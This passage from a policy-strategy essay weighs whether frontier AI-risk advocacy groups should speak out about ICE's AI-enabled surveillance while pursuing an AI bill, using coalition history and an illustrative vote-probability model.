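The argument for limiting the rule to "citizens" is that the public is far more willing to accept monitoring of people without legal status than of citizens. Republicans can support such a rule without appearing to obstruct deportation. It could also be a first step toward broader protection, since agencies barred from buying citizens' location data might have to stop buying datasets that mix it with everyone else's.

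An immigrant-rights organisation could read the word "citizens" as permission to monitor everyone else, and noncitizens are the people most likely to be arrested in immigration enforcement. The organisation might not object to the word in a statement about the Pentagon, but it would be much harder to defend in a statement about ICE.

Some evidence suggests that these allies care more about demands than vocabulary. On 14 April, the chairs of the Hispanic, Asian Pacific American and Progressive caucuses and dozens of other Democrats sent a letter to congressional leaders (Congressional Hispanic Caucus, 2026). It refers to "Americans" throughout, but one of its three demands is specifically for immigrants, and it ends with the rights of "every person in the United States". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights endorsed that letter and also signed the June letter, which sought protections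 only for "Americans", so the word alone did not stop it from signing.

A citizens-only rule also has a practical flaw that might persuade Republicans. An agency often can't tell who is a citizen until it has searched the data, as the errors in the Medicaid files suggest. It would therefore have to search citizens' records to find out whom the rule protects.

"People in the United States" avoids this problem, and "the people" is also the term in the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. A Republican who objects to the phrase would have to explain how an agency could protect citizens without it. The signers of the March letter included the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, where three of the persuadable House Republicans are from. But most of the other signers were progressive, so the letter isn't evidence that conservatives in general like the phrase.

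### Warrants, audits and limits on power

A group can also avoid the choice between citizens and everyone by describing what the government must do.

**A warrant rule** requires an agency to persuade a judge before it acts. In the debate over Section 702, the law on intercepting foreigners' messages, reformers want a warrant both for searches of Americans' messages and for purchases from data brokers. *Letter of Support*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, explains that if Congress required warrants only for searches, agencies could buy the same information. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, have a bill to renew Section 702 with such limits, according to Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance*.

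The rule on purchases would help someone worried about ICE with phone location data, which ICE has bought, but not with tax or Medicaid records, which ICE gets from other agencies. An ally who works on Medicaid may therefore welcome the group's support and still want more.

The White House opposes this rule as well. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Trump demanded a renewal with no amendments, while Republican privacy advocates refused to pass one without a warrant requirement. Common Dreams' *'This Fight Is Nowhere Near Over,' Privacy Advocates Warn* (2026) reports that Speaker Johnson cancelled a vote in April because of their rebellion. A group that supports warrants therefore opposes the president, but it does so alongside a sizeable number of Republicans.

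**An audit duty** is closer to what frontier-risk groups know. A draft might read, "Any agency that uses AI to decide whom to investigate should let an independent auditor test the system and publish the results." In March, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a coalition of 17 attorneys general made a related request to Congress for transparency rules and for the deletion of unlawfully collected data and related AI models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* (2026). Deleting the models would matter because a model can retain patterns from data that an agency has already deleted.

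Audits do little to address the concerns of people who object to a tool even when it works. Lia Holland of Fight for the Future called face recognition "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" in *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026). She objects that it builds databases of everyone's identity, movements and affiliations, whether ICE runs it or a shop's cameras supply the images. An auditor who made the software more accurate would make that problem worse. Republicans may worry instead that ICE's opponents would use audits to delay arrests.

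**A limit on concentrated power** can attract the widest range of supporters because it is the least specific. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), drafted in January, includes principles against concentrated power and for liberty and privacy. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* names the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and Steve Bannon among the signatories. The teachers' union and Public Citizen campaigned against ICE that winter, and Bannon is one of the best-known populists on the right.

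The signatories could all sign because the declaration does not mention ICE, immigration or any agency, and asks them only to agree with the "spirit" of its principles. Its section on power is mostly about companies. A group that wanted to address surveillance could add a sentence such as "No president should be able to use AI to identify and punish lawful critics." This would cover protesters in Minneapolis, but not people whom ICE wants to deport.

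### How surveillance coalitions handled immigration

The campaign over Section 702 brought together groups that disagree about immigration, mainly by putting different demands in separate letters.

The March letter asked only for limits on data purchases. The April letter from the caucus chairs also called for repeal of the "visa vetting" provision, which lets the government search Section 702 data for the messages of immigrants entering the country, including long-standing residents returning from a trip. Demand Progress' *Civil Society Leaders Applaud CAPAC, CHC & CPC Chairs* (2026) lists 38 endorsers of the April letter. Thirty-one of them had also signed the March letter, so they had been willing to sign a letter without the immigrant demand. None of the frontier-risk groups was among the 38, although it's not known whether anyone asked them.

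Americans for Prosperity sent Congress its own letter, so it could ask for much the same limits as the progressive groups without appearing beside them. This approach suits a group that worries more about being associated with the other signers than about the demand itself.

In November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill. The signers listed complaints from both sides, including searches aimed at political campaigns and at protesters on the left and right. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their principle that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president".

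A group can still be hurt by its partners' other statements. Demand Progress helped convene the March and November letters, which use fairly neutral language, but its own petition, *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, refers to the "increasingly unhinged, authoritarian Trump White House". Its press release on the March letter named the Future of Life Institute as one of eight notable signers, alongside MoveOn and Indivisible, two large progressive organisations. An opponent of a frontier AI bill could show a Republican office both the petition and the press release. Before signing a letter, a group should read what the organiser publishes elsewhere and ask which names will appear in the press release.

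The next request will probably come soon. Section 702 expired in June, but surveillance under it can continue until March 2027, so Congress may be debating warrants just as sponsors reintroduce their AI bills. If leaders put a Section 702 renewal and AI duties in the same defence bill, a group that signed the November letter would have to choose between them.

### Would the group say the same of a Democrat?

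Republicans have good reason to suspect that critics of surveillance care mostly about who is president, because politicians in both parties have changed their positions when the presidency changed hands. In April 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Trump told Republicans to "KILL FISA". Common Dreams' *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program* (2026) recounts that two years later he asked them to "UNIFY" behind an extension without changes. Mother Jones reports that Democrats largely supported renewal in 2024, but all but four House Democrats opposed renewal without changes in 2026.

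The Electronic Frontier Foundation can answer the suspicion more easily than most frontier-risk groups because it has a record to point to. It told Techdirt readers that its work to reform Section 702 "has been consistent across administrations". ICE's previous monitoring contract ran through all of Biden's term, and a group that ignored that contract will have to explain why it objects to the new one. The group could honestly answer that AI now allows ICE to do much more with the data, and it should have that answer ready.

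A board can test a draft by replacing the names in it. It can ask whether the group would publish the same sentence within a week if a Democratic president's FBI used the same AI tools to search bank, church and gun-shop records for signs of right-wing extremism. If the group's leaders hesitate, Republicans are right to doubt the original statement.

The group can easily apply the general rule to both parties if it means it. Its objection to the IRS transfers is consistent if it would also defend conservative donors' tax records. A call to abolish ICE is harder to present as nonpartisan, since ICE also deported people under Barack Obama and Biden, and a group that first noticed the agency under Trump will look partisan. The published rule of silence also has to apply to both parties, so the group would have to stay quiet if a Democratic president stopped deportations, even if its staff wanted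 to celebrate.

It helps to include an example from a Democratic administration in the statement itself. The best one is the gap in DHS's public list of ICE's AI tools in May 2024, when Biden was president. Mackler, writing for Lawfare, uses that gap to argue that errors in hidden systems come to light only after agencies depend on them. A group that cites the gap criticises both administrations for the same failure. This won't convince every Republican, but it gives sympathetic ones something to quote.

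### May a group stay silent about serious harm?

If a group's leaders believe that ICE's use of data is doing serious harm and that advanced AI could kill everyone, they have to decide whether it would be wrong to keep quiet about ICE to pass an AI law.

The argument for silence is that another statement would protect almost nobody, since more than 1,000 organisations have already asked Congress to stop funding ICE and Border Patrol. But the statement might lose a Republican senator whose vote decides the AI bill. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the bill would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, and a statement that made the bill one percentage point less likely to pass would mean 800 fewer lives saved. On this argument, leaders who speak may be easing their consciences while putting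 other people at greater risk, including immigrants, who would die in an AI catastrophe too.

Silence also has respectable precedent. The International Committee of the Red Cross usually keeps what it sees in prisons confidential so that governments will let it return. A group's donors gave it money to work on AI, so its leaders have no obvious right to risk its reputation for their own views about deportation. On this view, silence isn't dishonest as long as the group never denies what it believes.

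The argument for speaking is that if a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the harm from ICE's data sharing, it also outweighs almost anything else a government might do, and the group would have to stay silent about that too. The immigrants harmed by its silence also have not agreed to it. The Red Cross keeps quiet so that it can help the same prisoners it has visited, whereas a frontier-risk group would keep quiet about immigrants to win votes for a different law.

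Experts may also have a special duty to speak up. Legislators rely on them to say when an AI system is unreliable, and could take their silence about a face-matching app as a sign that it works. Finally, if a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove, surveillance is part of the catastrophe these groups exist to prevent. Such a change might be so gradual that by the time everyone recognised it, objecting would be dangerous. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* reports that DHS subpoenaed Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information on users who had criticised ICE, which may be an early sign of this change.

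Much of the disagreement is about facts. Silence is easiest to justify if a group's statement on ICE would add nothing and would lose Republican votes, but those two claims are unlikely to both be true. Republican offices probably won't notice a statement too obscure to help any immigrants, and a statement prominent enough to lose a senator's support might do some good. The case for silence is therefore strongest when an opponent of the AI bill is ready to publicise a statement that ICE and its critics would otherwise ignore. A group has the most reason to speak when it knows something about a tool that others don't.

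A group that chooses silence can still decide now what would make it speak out. Its board could privately commit, for example, to speak out if an agency uses AI to select people for arrest because of lawful criticism, or defies a final court order on its use of data. The board should name someone to check every few months whether either has happened, because there will always be pressure to wait until after the next vote.

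## Work the decision through with numbers and watch for errors

A frontier-risk group can compare speaking out with staying silent by estimating how likely its bill is to become law in each case. The results below show which of the group's guesses matter most to the decision, but they don't estimate its actual chances, because the inputs are invented.

### A small model of the Senate

Suppose all 56 Democratic senators vote for a frontier AI bill and 20 Republicans are persuadable. If the group stays silent about ICE, each of the 20 has a 50% chance of voting yes, independently of the others. President Trump has a 20% chance of signing the bill. It needs four Republican votes if he signs it and 11 if he vetoes it. Twenty is generous, since only six Republican senators have publicly signaled that they are open to such a bill.

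The chance that at least *k* of the 20 vote yes, when each does so with probability *p*, is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(20, *n*) *p*<sup>*n*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>20−*n*</sup>, summed from *n* = *k* to 20

where C(20, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* senators out of 20. If *S* is the chance that Trump signs, the chance that a bill becomes law once it gets a floor vote is

*S* × P(at least 4) + (1 − *S*) × P(at least 11)

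For the silent group this is 0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0.412, or about 53%. The table compares the silent group with two groups that speak. One group's statement lowers each Republican's chance of voting yes by one percentage point, and the other's lowers it by five.

| | Silent | Speaks, one-point loss | Speaks, five-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Republican votes yes | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| At least 4 vote yes | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
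| At least 11 vote yes | 41.2% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| The bill becomes law after a floor vote | 52.9% | 50.1% | 39.8% |

On average, ten of the 20 vote yes if the group is silent, and nine do after the five-point loss. A bill that Trump signs needs only four of them, so the group almost always has the votes either way. Overriding a veto takes 11, just above both averages, and losing one expected vote cuts the chance of an override by about two-fifths. Nearly all the harm from speaking therefore comes from bills that Trump vetoes.

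### How much allies would have to help

Leaders have to schedule a vote before any of this matters. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders that month to hold a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Democrats will make those scheduling decisions from January. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker and that Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. Progressive allies have more influence with both men than with the Republicans they replace.

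Speaking pays if it raises the chance of a floor vote by more than it lowers the chance of winning afterwards. The break-even point is the silent group's chance of success divided by the speaking group's:

- After a five-point loss, 52.9 ÷ 39.8 is 1.33, so allies would have to raise the chance of a floor vote by about a third.
- After a one-point loss, 52.9 ÷ 50.1 is 1.06, so they would have to raise it by about 6%.

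If a group that stays silent has a 30% chance of a floor vote, those increases would raise the chance to about 40% and 32%. To reach 40%, allies would have to secure a vote for one in seven of the bills that would otherwise not get one. That is a lot to expect from a union or a civil-liberties group in return for one statement. Reaching 32% is much easier, and one committee chair who cares about surveillance might be enough.

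The same ratio applies if allies punish silence instead of rewarding speech. If a group's silence lowers the bill's chance of a floor vote from 40% to 30%, the group loses about as much as one that spoke and took the five-point loss. If the chance of a floor vote is already above 75%, help from allies can't make up for the five-point loss, because the chance can't rise above 100%.

In the earlier invented example, a statement loses one persuadable Republican in 16. That loss would lower a 50% chance to about 47%, which is between the two cases.

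### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The decimals let readers check the arithmetic. The last two columns show how much the chance of a floor vote would have to rise for speaking to be worthwhile.

| Assumption | Silent | One-point loss | Five-point loss | Rise needed, one point | Rise needed, five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 52.9% | 50.1% | 39.8% | 5.6% | 33% |
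| Only six Republicans are persuadable | 6.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 35% |
| Five Democrats vote no | 15.4% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 30% |
| Congress never overrides a veto | 20.0% | 20.0% | 19.9% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Speaking cuts the chance of a signature to 15% | 52.9% | 47.0% | 36.1% | 13% | 47% |
| No overrides, and speaking cuts the chance of a signature to 15% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 14.9% | 33% | 34% |
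| Must-pass bill that Trump signs 90% of the time | 94.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Must-pass bill that any of four Republican negotiators can block | 41.0% | 39.0% | 31.6% | 5.2% | 29% |
| State bill that needs 2 of 10 persuadable Republicans | 98.9% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

With six persuadable Republicans instead of 20, an override is impossible and the bill is much less likely to become law, but the rise needed hardly changes. The same is true when five Democrats defect. A group can therefore decide whether to speak without settling how many Republicans are persuadable, though it does need a view on Trump's vetoes.

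**Vetoes and overrides.** The first calculation probably overstates the chance of an override, because it gives a Republican the same chance of defying a veto as of voting for the bill. In January 2026 the House voted on Trump's first two vetoes since his return to office. Both bills had passed Congress unanimously, according to Reuters' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*. Only 35 House Republicans voted to override the veto of a Colorado water project, and only 24 voted to override the veto of a bill for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* quotes one Republican who voted to sustain both vetoes: "My constituents want me to stand with Trump." In Trump's first term, Congress overrode one of his ten vetoes.

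If overrides never succeed, the bill becomes law only if Trump signs it, and it then needs only four Republican votes. Losing a Republican vote or two would therefore barely reduce its chances. The group's question is then whether its statement could change Trump's mind about signing.

The Miccosukee veto is the best evidence that it could. The bill would have had the government protect a tribal settlement in the Everglades from flooding. The tribe had sued the administration over an immigration detention centre nearby. In *Congressional Bill H.R. 504 Vetoed* (2025), Trump objected that the work would cost up to $14 million and that nobody had authorised the settlement. He also wrote that the tribe had "actively sought to obstruct reasonable immigration policies". Axios' *Trump's first vetoes of second term reject bipartisan bills* (2025) concluded that he was punishing the tribe for the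 lawsuit. The bill's sponsor was a Republican Trump had endorsed, and the White House had given no warning of a veto.

A frontier-risk group differs from the tribe in ways that should reduce the danger. The tribe took the government to court and stood to benefit from federal money, while an AI bill would give the group neither money nor land. A veto of a national AI law would also attract far more attention than a veto of flood protection for one settlement. Still, suppose Congress has no realistic chance of overriding a veto, and a statement lowers the chance of a signature from 20% to 15%. Allies would then have to raise the chance of a floor vote by a third to make up for it, even if the statement loses the group almost no votes in Congress.

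Congress has already put AI rules in a must-pass bill. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes provisions in the last defence bill on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Those rules apply to the government, but duties on private developers would meet more resistance.

If Trump signs such a bill nine times in ten, a group can speak and lose few votes. But the Republicans who negotiate the text may be able to remove the AI duties without a vote. Suppose there are four of them, each with a 20% chance of objecting. All four then accept the duties 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a statement raises each one's chance of objecting to 25%, that falls to 32%, and the group again needs a large gain from its allies. A must-pass bill may also move slowly. On 14 July a Senate vote to begin debate on this year's defence bill failed with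 50 in favour and 46 against, ten short of the 60 needed, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026).

**State bills.** In a state where a bill needs only two of ten persuadable Republicans, even a five-point loss is nearly harmless. But in Utah, one Republican leader can stop a bill, and progressive groups have little influence over him. If a statement lowered his chance of allowing a vote from 50% to 45%, allies would have to raise the bill's chance of clearing its other steps by 11% to compensate.

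### What the model omits

An override also needs 28 to 31 House Republicans if every Democrat votes for it. The 35 who voted to override the Colorado veto would be enough, but the 24 on the Florida bill would not, nor would the 18 who voted in June to send aid to Ukraine (Green, 2026, *18 House Republicans defy Trump and vote to send $1.3 billion*). The Republican caucus was also larger for all three votes than it will be in January. Including the House would lower the chance of an override below the 41% in the first table, perhaps well below, and so make Trump's signature matter more.

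**Party leaders.** Republicans don't vote independently. On 19 May the Senate voted 50–47 to bring forward a resolution to withdraw US forces from hostilities with Iran. On 24 June it refused to take up the same resolution, 47–50. AP's *Senate GOP reverses course on Iran war vote after Trump berates them* (2026) reports that Trump berated Republican senators between the two votes over their opposition to the war, and that they held the late-night June vote to appease him. Only a few votes changed, but they changed together, in the direction he wanted.

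Accounts differ on how much leaders did to sustain the January vetoes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026) reports that leaders succeeded in "marshaling enough Republicans" to sustain them. Speaker Mike Johnson said that leaders were not telling members how to vote.

The arithmetic changes a lot if all 20 persuadable senators always vote the same way. The bill then gets all 20 votes or none, so its chance of passing a floor vote is the chance that the bloc says yes, whether it needs four of those votes or 11. To offset a drop in that chance from 50% to 45%, allies would have to raise the chance of a floor vote by 11% instead of 33%. The first calculation therefore exaggerates the harm from slightly annoying many senators. It also understates the harm from badly annoying one leader. If a statement led John Thune to lower the bloc's chance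 of voting yes from 50% to 30%, allies would have to raise the chance of a floor vote by 67%.

**The value of limiting surveillance.** The calculation so far counts only passing the AI bill, but a group may also think that a statement on ICE does some good by itself. With a 30% chance of a floor vote and no help from allies, the five-point loss lowers the chance of a law by about four percentage points, from 15.9% to 12.0%. Speaking is still worthwhile if the group values what the statement does for people under surveillance at more than 4% of the value of the whole AI law. With a one-point loss, that threshold falls to 0.8%.

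People who care about both goals will disagree about these percentages, and some would also put a lower value on the law. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* objected that safety campaigners propose laws and treaties that would restrict AI to the powerful few and so help would-be dictators. Someone who accepts even part of that argument has less reason to stay silent for the sake of a frontier AI bill, and more reason to want limits on government surveillance in the same year.

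### Signs that the choice was wrong

A group can't detect a mistake by counting votes, because the five-point loss removes only one expected vote out of 20, and chance would often move the total by two in either direction. It has to rely on what people tell it and on comparisons with groups that made the other choice.

| Sign | How to check it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican cosponsor withdraws | Look up the date in the public record of the bill, then ask the member's AI aide and the lead sponsor's staff what changed | A new preemption clause, White House pressure, or added duties |
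| An opponent of the bill quotes the statement | Ask friendly Republican aides to forward what they receive, and search testimony, advertisements and newsletters | The opponent was already attacking the group over its donors or staff |
| Republican offices stop meeting the group | Compare the same weeks for a similar group that stayed silent | Recess, new staff, or the move to a minority |
| An ally declines to sign a letter and says why | Ask whether it would sign the same text if another group had organised it | It dislikes the bill, or has no time |

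If Jay Obernolte leaves the FRONTIER Act, preemption may not be the only reason. Lori Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, Lau and colleagues write. Any of those changes could lead a Republican to drop his support, even if he had never heard of the group's statement. He also might not formally withdraw, since he could simply not sign the version that sponsors introduce in January. Before then, the group should ask each of this year's cosponsors whether they intend to sign the new version.

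A group can misread an ally's refusal in the same way. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, Broadband Breakfast reports. Its director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have passed, according to Keith. If EPIC declined to endorse a frontier AI bill because the bill set a weaker standard, a group that had stayed silent about ICE might wrongly blame its own silence.

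A quotation in an opponent's leaflet shows only that someone noticed the statement. The quotation is a warning sign if a Republican office repeats it as a reason for caution.

The best protection against false alarms is a comparison with a similar group that made no statement. Suppose a group that condemned the IRS transfers had 12 meetings with Republican offices in the two months before its statement and six in the two months after. If the silent group went from ten meetings to five over the same months, the calendar is a better explanation than punishment. If the silent group still had ten, the statement probably did some harm. Groups that trust one another could share these counts privately.

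The comparison only works if the group starts keeping records before it speaks or adopts a rule of silence. It should write down how likely it thinks each important office and main ally is to support the bill, and why. Otherwise, staff who opposed the decision will remember every office as having been friendly, and staff who supported it will remember the doubtful ones as already lost.

The group should also decide in advance what would change its mind. For example, it might stop a campaign if two Republican offices separately give the campaign as their reason for withdrawing, or end its silence if a major union withdraws because of that silence.

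### Events that should reopen the decision

Some events change the inputs so much that the group should redo the calculation even if nobody has complained.

- *Trump says that he would sign a particular bill.* If the chance of a signature rises to 80%, the five-point loss requires only a 4% rise in the chance of a floor vote. But the group then has a willing president to lose, so it should be more careful about a campaign that he would notice personally.
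- *Leaders put AI duties in a must-pass bill.* The group should find out who is negotiating the text before it says anything else about ICE. This is urgent if the same bill renews Section 702.
- *Senate Democrats abolish the filibuster.* A bill that Trump signs would then need no Republican senators. In this model that adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of passage, because the group nearly always had those four votes. If only six Republicans are persuadable, it matters far more, and the chance for a silent group rises from 6.9% to 20%.
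- *Congress holds hearings on government surveillance.* Democrats and outside groups have signalled that their oversight will cover federal agencies' AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues. A member could ask the group's witness about ICE in public, and "no comment" would then be a quotable answer.
- *ICE starts using a frontier model to choose whom to arrest.* The group's staff might then know more about the tool's failures than other critics do.
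- *A court changes what ICE may receive.* A statement that calls a transfer unlawful could become wrong overnight, and so could one that accepts it as lawful.
- *Doug Fiefia reintroduces his bill in Utah.* A group working on it needs a separate calculation for Utah, and should remember that a national statement will reach legislators there as well.
- *Agents kill or wrongly arrest someone after an AI system identifies them.* Allies would expect an answer within hours, and some Republicans might want one too. The group should have a draft ready.
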